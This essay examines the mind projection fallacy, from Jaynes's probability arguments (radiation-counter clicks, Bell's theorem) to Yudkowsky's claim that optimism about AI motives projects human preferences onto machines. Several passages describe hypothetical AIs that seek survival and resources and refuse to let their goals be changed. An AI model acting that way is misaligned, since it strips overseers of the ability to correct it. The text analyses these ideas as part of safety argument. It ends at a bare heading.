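# The mind projection fallacy as an explanation of optimism about AI motives

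## What the diagnosis says and which essays made it

The mind projection fallacy is the mistake of treating a feature of one's own mind, such as an idea or a state of ignorance, as a feature of the world. The physicist E. T. Jaynes named it while arguing about probability. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and human reasoning, used it to explain why people who thought about powerful AI so often expected it to be friendly. He argued that they were mistaking what they found in their own minds for a fact about the machine.

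In the reasoning he had in view, someone asks what an AI much cleverer than any person would do. Nobody has met one, so she puts herself in its place and considers what seems sensible, which works well enough with strangers. Curing diseases seems sensible, and wiping out humanity hardly occurs to her, so she concludes that the AI will be kind. She may add that anything so intelligent would surely see the point of kindness. But these judgments all came from a human brain, whose sympathies have an evolutionary history that no machine shares. Unless the AI works like that brain, she has learned only what she would do in its place.

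Yudkowsky (2006) traced the habit to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it well by imagining themselves in its position, and people still use this method on things that are not human. Expecting humanlike properties in something nonhuman is called anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky used the term anthropomorphic optimism for the special case of predicting that a nonhuman process will produce the outcome one would choose oneself.

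### The vocabulary of AI goals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky meant the term to describe outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He thought such a machine was possible, and most of the document proposes ways to build one. But he criticised the expectation that friendliness would arise by itself, or from a design whose author could not explain how.

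An optimization process is anything that reliably steers towards some outcomes over others. A person planning a journey is one, and so is natural selection, which produced wings and eyes without thinking. The term lets a writer discuss what something brings about without assuming that it has a mind like ours, or any mind.

In his 2006 text Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds, which he calls mind design space. Humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner, inside a larger but still tiny circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is kinds of minds nobody has met. The map sits within a larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection, a process that is not a mind. Two AI designs, he suggests, might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He concludes from the size of mind design space that anthropomorphism is not a legitimate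 way to reason about AI. Size alone does not quite establish that, because engineers do not choose designs at random. If their methods kept producing minds similar to human ones, the rest of the space would matter much less.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In the stock example, a brilliant planner aims only to increase the number of paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because those means help with nearly any goal. In the comments beneath *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered a reader who had argued that, if objective values exist, a good share of possible minds would approximate them. He imagined one AI devoted to paperclips and another devoted to cheesecake. Each would try to survive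 and to capture all the resources in the universe, and each would want the other gone. On his account, two agents can agree completely about useful means without sharing any morality.

He later put both theses to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which of them Caplan denied. In that version, an AI could harm people without hating them, because it may have another use for their atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

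Neither thesis is about why people are optimistic. A reader could accept both and still think Yudkowsky was wrong about why other people are hopeful, or could accept his explanation and doubt that an AI would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

### From a 2001 design document to a 2008 blog

Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he cofounded that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. One of the document's main parts is titled "Beyond Anthropomorphism", and several of its headings concern selfish or rebellious machines, so the optimists were not the first to attack humanlike assumptions about AI.

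On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent drafts of two chapters to a handful of transhumanist and AI mailing lists and asked readers to report any gross mistakes (*Two draft papers*, 2006). *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) surveys the psychology of error. The other chapter is about AI, and its draft of 31 August 2006 contains the account of ancestors and the map of minds. Yudkowsky remarks in that draft that, as far as he could tell in January 2006, there were no major works on the subject to cite. Oxford University Press published the AI chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

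The chapter also gives his reason for caring about this error. Few people would press a button they knew would cause a catastrophe, but someone who is confidently wrong about what the button does may press it. He imagines researchers who assemble a powerful AI from working parts, without deeply understanding the whole, and believe it will be friendly. Ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is survivable, he writes, as long as the researchers know they are ignorant. This is a good practical reason to examine optimists' mistakes first, since optimists are the people likely to go ahead and build, but it is not evidence that they make more mistakes than anyone else.

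The remaining two texts were blog posts. According to the article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on a critical wiki, Yudkowsky began blogging on *Overcoming Bias* with the economist Robin Hanson, and founded the community site LessWrong as an offshoot of it. *[SEQ RERUN] Mind Projection Fallacy*, part of a later series for rereading the posts, dates "Mind Projection Fallacy" to 11 March 2008. "Anthropomorphic Optimism" followed on 4 August. By then he had been arguing against humanlike assumptions about AI for seven years, and regular readers would have recognised the theme even when he didn't state it.

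Yudkowsky has continued to make this diagnosis. He and Nate Soares warn in "Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism," an online supplement to their much later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, against picturing an AI that hates people as a person might, or one that misreads its instructions like a runaway machine. They expect AI to be stranger than either, and mostly indifferent to us.

### Which text uses which term

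An explicit statement that people who expect friendly AI are committing the mind projection fallacy is hard to find in the writings of 2006 to 2008. *Mind Projection Fallacy*, the March text reproduced on Read the Sequences, a website for the later book edition of the blog posts, discusses an alien on a magazine cover and a dispute over the meaning of the word "sound", and complains about Kant and Hume. It does not mention AI.

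The August text, Read the Sequences' *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, has the opposite gap, since it does not mention Jaynes or his term. Its main example is a group of biologists who expected predators to limit their own breeding, and AI comes up only briefly. Yudkowsky says that he sometimes sees the error undisguised in his work, imagines telling someone that an AI will not necessarily work as they do, and admits to "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI". By "the fallacy" he means anthropomorphism here.

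Only Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI brings together the mind projection fallacy and optimism about AI motives, and it names the fallacy only in a parenthesis. While discussing anthropomorphic bias, he describes the magazine cover and adds that the artist's mistake is a case of what Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy. Strictly, then, he applies the term to the artist. A few pages later, when he discusses researchers who wrongly expect an AI to be friendly, he doesn't mention Jaynes.

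Readers have to assemble the diagnosis from separate essays, but the parts fit together. According to the March essay, the artist treats attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. In August Yudkowsky makes the same point about plans. He writes that whether an option ranks high or low "is not an inherent property of the option"; the ranking belongs to whatever process is doing the preferring. Someone who thinks that kindness is simply the sensible course, and that any intelligence must therefore arrive at it, commits the mind projection fallacy, though the essay doesn't use that name, because she mistakes a ranking in her own head for a property of kindness.

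How the essays combine into the diagnosis depends on which definition of the fallacy one takes, though. In the chapter, Yudkowsky reports that Jaynes meant confusing states of knowledge with properties of objects. In the March essay, he credits Jaynes with a wider definition, projecting the properties of one's own mind onto the external world, and adds that Jaynes was most concerned with probabilities. There Yudkowsky openly generalises only the range of cases, extending it to the dispute over "sound" and the alien on the cover. The diagnosis of AI optimism needs the wider definition, because a preference is not a state of knowledge.

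### Three claims inside the diagnosis

The full argument consists of three separate claims. The first is that people project, using their own minds to fill in what they don't know about an unfamiliar one. The second is that projection doesn't justify a prediction, because an outcome that seems natural to a human may not be natural to something that works differently. The third is that people who expect a friendly AI do so because they are projecting. Evidence for one claim can have no bearing on the others, but the literature often fails to distinguish them.

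The claim that people project is psychological, and experiments can test it, for instance by asking people to retell stories about an imaginary superintelligent computer and checking whether they add human limitations. Historical errors are also evidence where scientists recorded their guesses and the answer was later discovered. In an exchange under the August essay, a reader objected that human populations short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and kept them from having children, and that Yudkowsky was too optimistic about people when he offered birth control as the solution a person would think of. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that the cruel solution would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists, not that no human would think of it. On this reading, people project the thinking of people like themselves, so their forecasts can fail even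 for other humans.

The claim about licence is partly logical, since "I would do it" does not entail "it will do it". But *Anthropomorphic Optimism* opens by saying that consulting one's own brain is unjustified when the thing to be predicted has a causal structure very different from a brain's, and how different a given AI is from a human is a question of fact. Yudkowsky's chapter supports this qualification. He cites a 1953 theorem of Rice's, by which no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even simple multiplication. Engineers nevertheless make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Civil engineers do the same with bridges and add a margin of safety. Knowledge of how a system came to be can therefore license a prediction about it, including a hopeful one. When a reader of the August essay despaired of anyone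 escaping the bias, Yudkowsky answered that bridges stay up all the same, and that the remedy was a mathematics of Friendly AI capable of precise predictions. He added that the vaguely optimistic arguments of "meddling dabblers" about their own designs could be discarded.

Jaynes's work on probability bears on the claim about licence because it concerns what a person may infer from her own ignorance. Cases in which someone tested a humanlike guess about a nonhuman process in a laboratory also bear on it. The most direct evidence comes from trained AI systems, above all language models, which first learn to predict text that people wrote. If humanlike expectations predicted the behaviour of such systems well, the guess would have a justification that Yudkowsky's map of minds did not anticipate. His warning would still hold if those expectations predicted badly, or predicted well only in familiar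 situations.

The claim that optimists in particular are projecting is much harder to test, partly because of how Yudkowsky states it. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* he defines optimism as ranking the possibilities by one's own preferences and letting a high-ranking one become the prediction. Optimists in that sense project by definition, and a person who expects a good outcome because she has studied how developers train the system doesn't count as one. He also expects that people who are shown the flaw will keep their conclusion and find new reasons for it, and he doubts that the details of those reasons matter much. People certainly do this, but the suspicion applies equally to a bad excuse and a good argument, and only examining the argument can show which one the optimist has offered.

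This claim can be checked against the written record by seeing what reasons optimists gave and whether those reasons hold up without assuming that an AI thinks like a human. The check also needs a comparison group. The 2006 chapter's own example of a humanlike AI is Agent Smith of *The Matrix*, an enemy whose face twists in human disgust as he interrogates a prisoner. If people can project malice as easily as kindness, then showing that they project does not show that the optimists are the ones who are wrong.

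## Jaynes's original argument about probability

Edwin Jaynes (died 1998) was a theoretical physicist who spent much of his career arguing about what a probability is. According to *Honesty in Inference* (2004), a review of his last book in American Scientist, he was best known for championing the principle of maximum entropy. Under that principle, the best probability distribution is the most uncertain one that agrees with what you know, because it adds no other assumptions. The same concern about claiming more than you know led him to criticize the mind projection fallacy. He thought physicists and statisticians kept attributing to nature things that existed only in their own heads.

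Jaynes made the argument in two conference papers. *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) compares the fallacy to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. People cast their private thoughts onto the world in a similar way, he wrote, and their egos tempt them to do it. *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) divides the fallacy into two "complementary forms". In form A, a person mistakes something she imagined for a real property of nature. In form B, she takes her own ignorance of something to mean that nature hasn't settled it.

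Yudkowsky gives a simple case of form B in *Probability is in the Mind*, the companion to his March 2008 essay. You are told that a coin is biased, but not which way, and you flip it and cover it with your hand. Frequentists, who define a probability as a long-run frequency, refuse to say that the chance of heads is one half, because that is the only frequency a biased coin cannot have. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of someone's information, say one half because you have no reason to favour either side. Yudkowsky then imagines a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics that watches a coin-flipping machine and predicts each result with 90% accuracy. The robot and a human onlooker should give different probabilities for the same flip, and neither probability is a property of the coin.

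Jaynes dated his discovery of the fallacy to late 1987, though he said the problem had bothered him vaguely for forty years. As an undergraduate he had learned about Bose and Fermi statistics, the rules physicists use to count the arrangements of identical particles. His teachers justified the rules by saying that the particles behave differently because we cannot tell them apart. As a graduate student at Berkeley he heard J. R. Oppenheimer present the same argument as deep wisdom, and he was too intimidated to object. To Jaynes it sounded like a claim to psychokinesis, since it implied that a physicist's ability to tell particles apart could change what they do. A year at St John's College, Cambridge, started him on new lines of thought, which led a few years later to what he called a "sudden flash of understanding". He blamed the long delay partly on the error's lack of a name.

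Jaynes's objection to the teaching is sound, but it doesn't apply to the physics. A physicist can say that swapping two identical particles produces no new arrangement. That is a claim about the particles, not about anyone's ability to tell them apart, and experiments can check it.

### Eight clicks in four hours

Jaynes's most careful example concerns events that arrive at a constant average rate, such as clicks on a radiation counter. He used symbols, but numbers make the example easier to follow. A counter records 8 clicks in four hours. How many came in the first hour?

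Call the rate r clicks an hour, and assume that, once you know r, clicks in one stretch of time tell you nothing about clicks in another. The chance of exactly n clicks in t hours is then

e^(−rt) × (rt)^n / n!

which is the Poisson distribution. If you know r, hearing how many clicks came in the first hour does nothing to improve your forecast for the other three. It is natural to expect the same in reverse. Later clicks cannot cause earlier ones, so if probabilities described causes, the total of 8 would be irrelevant to the first hour and you would go on expecting r clicks in it.

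To find the chance of k clicks in the first hour given the total, multiply the chance of k in that hour by the chance of 8 − k in the other three, and divide by the chance of 8 in all four:

[e^(−r) × r^k / k!] × [e^(−3r) × (3r)^(8−k) / (8−k)!] ÷ [e^(−4r) × (4r)^8 / 8!]

Both the product and the divisor contain e^(−4r) and r^8, so everything that involves the rate cancels. This remains:

[8! / (k! × (8−k)!)] × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(8−k)

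If 8 clicks occur in four hours, each has a 1/4 chance of falling in the first hour. The number of clicks in that hour therefore follows a binomial distribution with 8 trials and a mean of 2.

| Clicks in the first hour | Rate known to be 2 an hour, total unknown | Rate known to be 5 an hour, total unknown | Total known to be 8, any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 3.4% | 26.7% |
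| 2 | 27.1% | 8.4% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 17.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 17.5% | 2.3% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 38.4% | 0.4% |

Someone who knows that the rate is 5 an hour expects 5 clicks in the first hour and gives about a 7% chance to nine or more. If she then learns that only 8 clicks came in the first four hours, she should expect 2 in the first hour, and nine or more is impossible. The first hour was over before the later clicks happened, so only her information has changed. The probability must therefore have been describing her information.

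Jaynes then supposed that nobody knows the rate. The answer must then be averaged over all the rates it might be, but it doesn't depend on the rate, so averaging does not change it. By contrast, not knowing the rate makes a forward forecast worse. He also predicted that, over many repetitions, estimates that use the total would have a smaller mean-square error than estimates from the rate alone, even if the rate is known exactly. The error is multiplied by one minus the fraction of the time in question, which makes it a quarter smaller here.

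The calculation proves the claim in Jaynes's abstract, that probabilities "need not" correspond to physical influences, but it doesn't establish everything he believed. It relies on the rate being constant, which is a fact about the radioactive source. If the source were fading, we should expect more than a quarter of the clicks in the first hour. So a probability can describe information and still be a better or worse guide to the world. Jaynes said this too, explaining that some distributions predict better because they contain more relevant information. The calculation also doesn't rule out real chances in nature, because it comes out the same if r is a physical tendency of the atoms, as most physicists suppose.

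Jaynes had another argument for his stronger view, that randomness exists only in the eye of the observer. One could write a hundred computer programs that set the time of each event by a complicated rule and still match the Poisson distribution in the long run. An experimenter who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data. She would be committing form B if she concluded that no rule existed, but the same data would give her no reason to conclude that one did.

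The 1989 paper has an example from physics with the same structure. A sugar molecule in water is as likely to get knocked to the left as to the right, so the best forecast of its future position is where it is now. The same reasoning applied to its past wrongly implies that on average it has not moved, and that sugar never spreads. Jaynes pointed out that we know more about the past, namely which side was more crowded, and that a molecule found here has probably come from that side. When he put that knowledge into Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on evidence, he obtained Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion in a few lines. No force pushes a molecule towards the emptier side. The drift appears when one asks where the molecules probably came from. Jaynes thought physicists had missed this derivation because it seemed wrong to them to change a probability merely because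 their knowledge had changed.

### The dispute over quantum theory

Jaynes aimed much of his anger at quantum theory, where his case is weakest. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum description of a particle often gives only probabilities, and there is nothing more to know. Jaynes called this a pure case of form B of the fallacy, because an experiment could show at most that nobody had found a cause for an event, not that it had none. Elsewhere he warned quantum theorists that one cannot prove a universal negative. *Back to the Wall* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, replies that the ancient Greeks proved there is no largest prime number, and its author admits to being more comfortable with quantum uncertainty than Jaynes was.

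The reply has some force here, because in 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that one kind of hidden cause cannot account for the predictions of quantum theory. In his example, two particles fly apart from a common source, and an experimenter at each end freely chooses a direction in which to measure the particle's spin. When both choose the same direction, the results are always opposite. The particles could produce this pattern by carrying their answers from the start. But Bell showed that if each result depends only on what the particles carried and on the choice made at that end, the results for different choices of direction must obey certain inequalities. Quantum theory predicts violations of these inequalities, and experiments by Alain Aspect and others found them.

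Jaynes thought Bell had made two hidden assumptions. One was that a conditional probability must express a physical influence. Jaynes countered with the example of drawing balls without replacement from an urn that holds ten, only one of them red. The chance that the first ball drawn was red is one in ten, but it falls to zero if you learn that the second was red, although the second draw did not affect the first. In the same way, he argued, a measurement on one particle might change only what we know about the other. He also objected that Bell had left out hidden causes that vary with time.

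Jaynes's objection about time fails. Russell O'Connor (2015), a self-described big fan of Jaynes, argues this in *Clearing Up “Clearing Up Mysteries”* using a theorem of Steve Gull's about two computers that run independently. A challenger sends each computer a stream of bits representing the experimenters' choices. No program can make the computers' answers match the quantum predictions in the long run, even if its behavior changes over time. Jaynes learned of the theorem at the meeting where he presented his own paper, and asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions. His urn example doesn't answer the theorem either, because two computers that shared a record of the draws could reproduce all of the urn's results.

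O'Connor does think part of Jaynes's argument survives. Bell's theorem doesn't require faster-than-light influences, because the many-worlds interpretation, on which a measurement has no single outcome, needs none.

Form B of the mind projection fallacy is the mistake of concluding that nature is indeterminate merely because one doesn't know the answer. It is a mistake even if nature turns out to be indeterminate in some respects. A physicist who rejects hidden local causes because of Bell's theorem and the experiments is not arguing from ignorance, and Jaynes was wrong to treat her as if she were. He also urged physicists to keep their "faith" that a rational explanation exists, because they would otherwise never find it, which may be good advice but is not evidence that the explanation exists.

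### Gods with minds like ours

Jaynes's 1990 paper on quantum theory opens with Montaigne's remark that man cannot make a worm and yet makes gods by the dozen. Jaynes then imagines people who know nothing of physical law but are aware of their own will. When a storm comes, they naturally ask who is causing it. They answer by inventing gods with "the same consciousness and volition as ourselves", who can also move things by thought, and they put one in charge of the weather and another in charge of the seas. Jaynes calls this "the first form" of the mind projection fallacy and the oldest device for dealing with ignorance.

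Jaynes cites no anthropological evidence for this history, but it shows that he thought people commit the mind projection fallacy when they face something powerful that they do not understand and give it a mind like their own. He used the term this way long before Yudkowsky applied it to a magazine illustration. Yudkowsky says people do something similar with AI. The main difference is that a storm has no mind, while an advanced AI may well make plans, in which case the error would lie only in assuming that its plans are like ours.

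In the same passage Jaynes defends imagination. Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein were his heroes because they imagined the right hypothesis. He contrasts the scientist, who tests and rejects a hundred hypotheses to find the right one, with the believer, who takes his first idea for a fact. By that standard, someone can guess that an AI will be kind because she would be kind without committing the fallacy. She commits it if she treats the guess as knowledge and doesn't look for a way to check it.

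Jaynes also wrote about AI directly. In a section of the 1990 paper, he argues that the field seemed to have stalled because its researchers refused to use Bayesian inference. Peter Cheeseman had argued for Bayesian methods in an eight-page article and met 62 pages of criticism from 26 authors. Jaynes mocks a program called GURU, which offered its users seven rules for combining "confidence factors" when probability theory has only one. He points out that a doctor judging whether a patient both has a high temperature and has been resting must consider how resting affects temperature, which the popular rules ignored. He does not discuss what a machine might want. The closest he comes is a reply to a critic who complained that Bayesian methods cannot invent hypotheses. Jaynes compares this to blaming a computer for not pushing its own button, and asks whether anybody would want it otherwise.

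### From probabilities to preferences

Yudkowsky's extension keeps much of Jaynes's idea, since the appeal of an outcome, like a probability, belongs to a particular mind. A person who treats the appeal as part of the outcome commits form A. Other readers have found the extension natural. *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?*, a post on LessWrong, reports a discussion in which the participants struggled to think of examples and ended with essentially two kinds, probability and taste, where taste meant confusing "I like this" with "this is good". *Mind Projection* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, also defines the fallacy broadly, to cover any feature that we wrongly project onto the world.

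But predicting that an AI will be kind requires a step from "this is good" to "so it will want this", whereas judgments of taste and probability don't involve forecasting what someone else will do. Jaynes was concerned with a person who confuses her knowledge with reality. On Yudkowsky's account, the AI optimist confuses her own preferences with those of another agent.

In Jaynes's system, two reasoners with the same information should assign the same probability, so the robot and the onlooker would agree about the coin if they pooled what they knew. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, two agents could share every fact and still have opposite preferences. An optimist who expects any sufficiently intelligent machine to adopt human values assumes that values behave as Jaynes thought probabilities do. That assumption needs an argument, which Jaynes does not provide.

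Yudkowsky's extension to AI is also less certain than Jaynes's original argument. Once we understand what a probability is, we can see that clicks in the fourth hour did not physically affect the first, however the counter works. But the belief that an AI will share some of our preferences could be right, and no similar calculation can rule it out. Yudkowsky's use of the term is therefore a fair development of Jaynes's remarks about gods, but it gets no support from the mathematics that makes Jaynes's case about probability so convincing. Jaynes's form B is less relevant to hopeful predictions, though critics can use it against pessimistic arguments from mind design space.

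The community that adopted the term has since widened its definition. The old LessWrong wiki followed Jaynes closely and described the fallacy as a failure to distinguish claims about belief from claims about reality. By April 2024, the wiki on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, had a wider definition, close to the one in Yudkowsky's March essay. Its example was a person who enjoys chocolate, decides that tastiness is a property of the chocolate, and concludes that "everyone else must like its taste too". That conclusion extends the fallacy to beliefs about other minds, as the argument about AI requires. LessWrong's own page still used the chocolate example in November 2024.

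LessWrong's current page on the mind projection fallacy no longer mentions Jaynes. It defines the fallacy as expecting "an overly direct resemblance" between the mind's intuitive language and the language of physical reality, a definition the Arbital website also carries. Its examples are a covered coin and a person who thinks a territory will fold up like its map. Neither involves anyone misjudging another mind. According to GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, the user RobertM last edited the page on 19 February 2025.

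## Imagined cases: the alien on the magazine cover and Agent Smith

Yudkowsky's standard illustration of the mind projection fallacy comes from the covers of pulp science fiction magazines of the early and mid twentieth century. Some showed a "bug-eyed monster", typically a giant insect-like alien, carrying off a beautiful woman in a torn dress. An alien insect shares no ancestors with us, and there is no obvious reason why it should want a woman. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the picture evidently seemed natural to the artist anyway.

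### Woman.sexiness

In the March 2008 essay, which Read the Sequences reproduces, Yudkowsky argues that the artist probably never asked what the alien found attractive. He thinks the artist found the woman attractive and took attractiveness to be a property of hers, like her height. He writes this as Woman.sexiness, using a programmer's notation for an entry in a record, alongside Woman.height and Woman.weight. Someone whose brain represents attractiveness this way feels that he is observing a fact rather than expressing a taste, and he expects the alien to notice the same fact. Yudkowsky rejects the alternative explanation that the artist believed all minds to be much alike and inferred from this what an alien would want.

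An alien with a tape measure would get the same height for the woman as the artist would, once they had agreed on units. But no instrument could measure how attractive she is by examining her alone, because attractiveness depends on who is looking.

Yudkowsky made the point more exact a few months later in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. There he treats attractiveness as a function, a rule that takes inputs and returns a number. The artist, whom he names Fred, uses a function with one input:

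Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

The correct function needs two:

Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

The symbols on the right mean that the result is a number that is zero or greater. Fred has left out the admirer, so he doesn't consider that the number might change when the admirer is a giant insect. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether a building is on the left or right side of the road without asking which way anyone is travelling.

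If you fix the admirer as Fred, you get a valid function of the woman alone, and programmers call this operation currying. In Yudkowsky's example, the woman scores 5 on Fred's function. On the monster Bloogah's function, she scores 0.01 and a slime mould scores 3. Fred and Bloogah can agree on all these numbers. Bloogah could learn to predict Fred's every infatuation, and it would still prefer the slime mould.

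The most useful part of the example for thinking about AI is that knowing what somebody values is separate from being moved by it, so a machine might understand human kindness thoroughly without being kind. But the notation shows only that attractiveness depends on the admirer, not how much it varies from one admirer to another. Yudkowsky allows that another man, John, might use exactly the same function as Fred, in which case Fred could predict John's tastes by consulting his own. The notation can't settle whether an AI resembles John or Bloogah, because that depends on the AI.

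### The illustrator's reply

In the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky imagines putting an objection to the illustrator. Wouldn't a giant male bug be more likely to desire giant female bugs? The illustrator thinks about it and comes back with a better story, which runs roughly like this:

1. The alien starts out liking hard exoskeletons.
2. It meets human women and finds that their skin is softer.
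3. It realises that soft skin is nicer.
4. It has advanced technology, so it re-engineers itself to like soft skin.

Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The illustrator now admits that the alien has a mind and that its tastes started out different from ours, but he has moved his own taste into the alien's reasoning, where it is harder to spot. The second step is sound, since anyone can measure softness. The third fails because a creature that likes hard exoskeletons will count softness as a defect. It could conclude that soft skin is nicer only if it already preferred soft skin, which is what the illustrator was supposed to be proving. Without that step, the alien could use its technology to change its tastes but would have no reason to.

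Fred reasons the same way in the later essay, but more bluntly. He says that the monster "may be an alien, but it's not stupid", as if taste could be right or wrong and a clever creature would correct its preference for slimy scales.

The illustrator's reply and Yudkowsky's answer are missing from the version that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) printed in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. There the text goes from the cover almost directly to a warning about rationalisation, and a footnote deals with Jaynes. This is a pity, because the reply is the part of the example that most resembles an argument people make about AI:

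1. The AI starts out with a goal that has nothing to do with people, such as making paperclips.
2. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns what people value and why.
3. It comes to see that human values are better than its own.
4. It can rewrite its own code, so it gives itself human values.

The second step is again plausible, since a powerful AI would have good reasons to understand the people around it. The third step requires the AI to judge by a standard that favors human values. If it judges by the number of paperclips, it will rank the rewrite lower, because a future in which it cares about people will probably contain fewer of them. The optimist prefers human values by her own standard and attributes that preference to the AI.

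Yudkowsky defends the general principle by saying that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. He was replying to people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could remove the constraints its makers had given it. He answers that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. If he is right, an AI would have no reason to replace bad goals with good ones, and every reason to keep good goals if it started with them.

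The murder pill is a slightly loaded example. Someone who hates exercise might gladly take a pill that made her enjoy it, since she also wants to be healthy. People often have preferences about their own preferences and sometimes act on them. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that the insect would not want to change unless evolution had given it "a distinctly human sense of meta-sexiness". So the safest version of the principle is that an agent judges a change to its goals by everything it currently wants. A paperclip-maker with no other wants will refuse to have its goal changed, while a machine with a messier set of wants, some of them about what sort of machine to be, might accept.

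Some philosophers hold a view that would support the third step. They think that there are moral facts and that anybody who fully understands them will be moved to act on them. If they are right, and if one of those facts is that we should be kind to human beings, then a sufficiently clever AI would discover it and act on it. An optimist who believes this is not projecting, but she has to defend the theory. She can't just point out how intelligent the AI will be, because intelligence helps only if the moral facts exist and can move a machine.

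### Agent Smith's disgust

The alien on the cover has a human taste, and Yudkowsky's other fictional example, Agent Smith in the 1999 film *The Matrix*, has a human emotion, disgust. Smith is a program that polices the simulated world in which machines keep humanity captive. He is calm and expressionless at first, but while interrogating the rebel leader Morpheus he admits how much human beings disgust him, and his face shows it.

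Yudkowsky introduces Smith after an argument about why we would fail to find this strange. If a complex trait, such as the machinery behind an emotion, needs ten independent genes, and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. A gene that works only when the other nine are present has little advantage while that is rare, so natural selection can build complicated machinery only out of parts that nearly everyone already has. This is why, on his account, people in every known culture feel disgust and show it with the same expression. We notice how people differ and forget what they all have in common, so an audience doesn't ask how a computer program acquired a reaction that evolution had to assemble piece by piece.

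In the interrogation, Smith loses his composure and reveals the disgust he has felt all along, as a person would under strain. A defender of the film could say that the agents have to pass for human inside the simulation, so a designer might well give them faces that move in human ways. That would explain how Smith could fake disgust, but not why he would feel it and hide it behind a calm manner.

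In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares find a second mistake in the same film, which they call mechanomorphism, or expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. They object to the reasoning that machines must be cold and unfeeling inside because they are hard and cold outside, and would therefore naturally be disgusted by messy, emotional humans, although disgust is itself an emotion.

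Smith is hard to explain with the one-input function. To make Fred's mistake, the filmmakers would have had to think of humanity as inherently disgusting and assume that a program would notice this. It seems more likely that they imagined being a clever machine stuck among people it despised, and asked themselves how they would feel.

### Ignoring a mind and imitating it

Yudkowsky and Soares now explain the magazine cover in this way too, though they say they are guessing. On their account, the writers and illustrators put themselves in the alien's place, as people do with one another. They imagined finding the woman attractive, and nothing about the scene struck them as odd. An alien lusting after a tree or a plate of pasta would have seemed absurd to them.

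The supplement keeps some of the older account, including the question of whether beautiful women aren't "just inherently attractive". And the 2006 draft already mentions that the artist may have got his image by consulting his own brain. But the 2008 and newer explanations describe different errors that need different remedies, since the artist never considers the alien's mind in the first, whereas in the second he considers it but assumes its contents match his own.

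If the artist had forgotten that the alien had a point of view, asking him what the alien finds attractive might be enough to make him see the problem. The question won't help if he had been imagining himself in the alien's place all along, because he has already concluded that the alien is attracted to the woman. He needs information about insects instead. The illustrator in the 2006 draft seems to make both errors, first forgetting the alien's mind when he paints the cover and then misimagining it when he defends the result.

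One reader of the March essay argued that the mind projection fallacy is separate from the error of assuming that other minds resemble one's own. Someone who makes the second error will assume that other minds also project the same qualities onto the world, so telling him that attractiveness is a projection will not change his forecast. Conversely, a property can be real even if an alien cannot perceive it.

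LessWrong's name for the error of imitation is the "typical mind fallacy." The post *Generalizing From One Example* takes the term from the professor David Berman, who illustrated it with a debate in the late 1800s about whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. The post's writer found it hard to believe that anyone had ever debated this, since "of course" we have mental images.

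A person can easily stop assuming that others perceive things the same way and still assume that they have the same tastes. In the discussion under *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?*, a contributor recalls having believed that everyone has the same favourite colour. The contributor reasoned that other people might see colours differently, so they must all love the experience of purple and have simply grown up calling it something else.

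The 2008 explanation of the cover also omits the artist's assumptions about the alien's mind. Even if he regards the woman as inherently attractive, he can't get from there to a kidnapping without assuming that the alien pursues attractive things, which a creature without desires wouldn't do. He must therefore have thought of the alien as having desires, even if he simply gave it a copy of his own mind.

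Both errors turn up in hopeful thinking about AI, but imitation fits the ordinary case better. A person who asks what she would do with an AI's powers, and answers that she would cure diseases, recognizes that the AI has a point of view but assumes it matches hers. Yudkowsky describes optimism this way in the 2006 draft, where he writes that people feel able to make predictions about something they know only to be an "intelligence", because the brain automatically puts itself in that thing's place. The one-input function fits the claim that kindness is just the sensible course and that any intelligent being would take it. People may well fall back on that claim when someone challenges their first guess. Only this second error is a mind projection fallacy in the sense of the March essay. The first optimist could accept that kindness is not a property of outcomes and still expect the AI to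 share her preferences, because only evidence about how the AI works would give her a reason to stop.

### The size of mind design space

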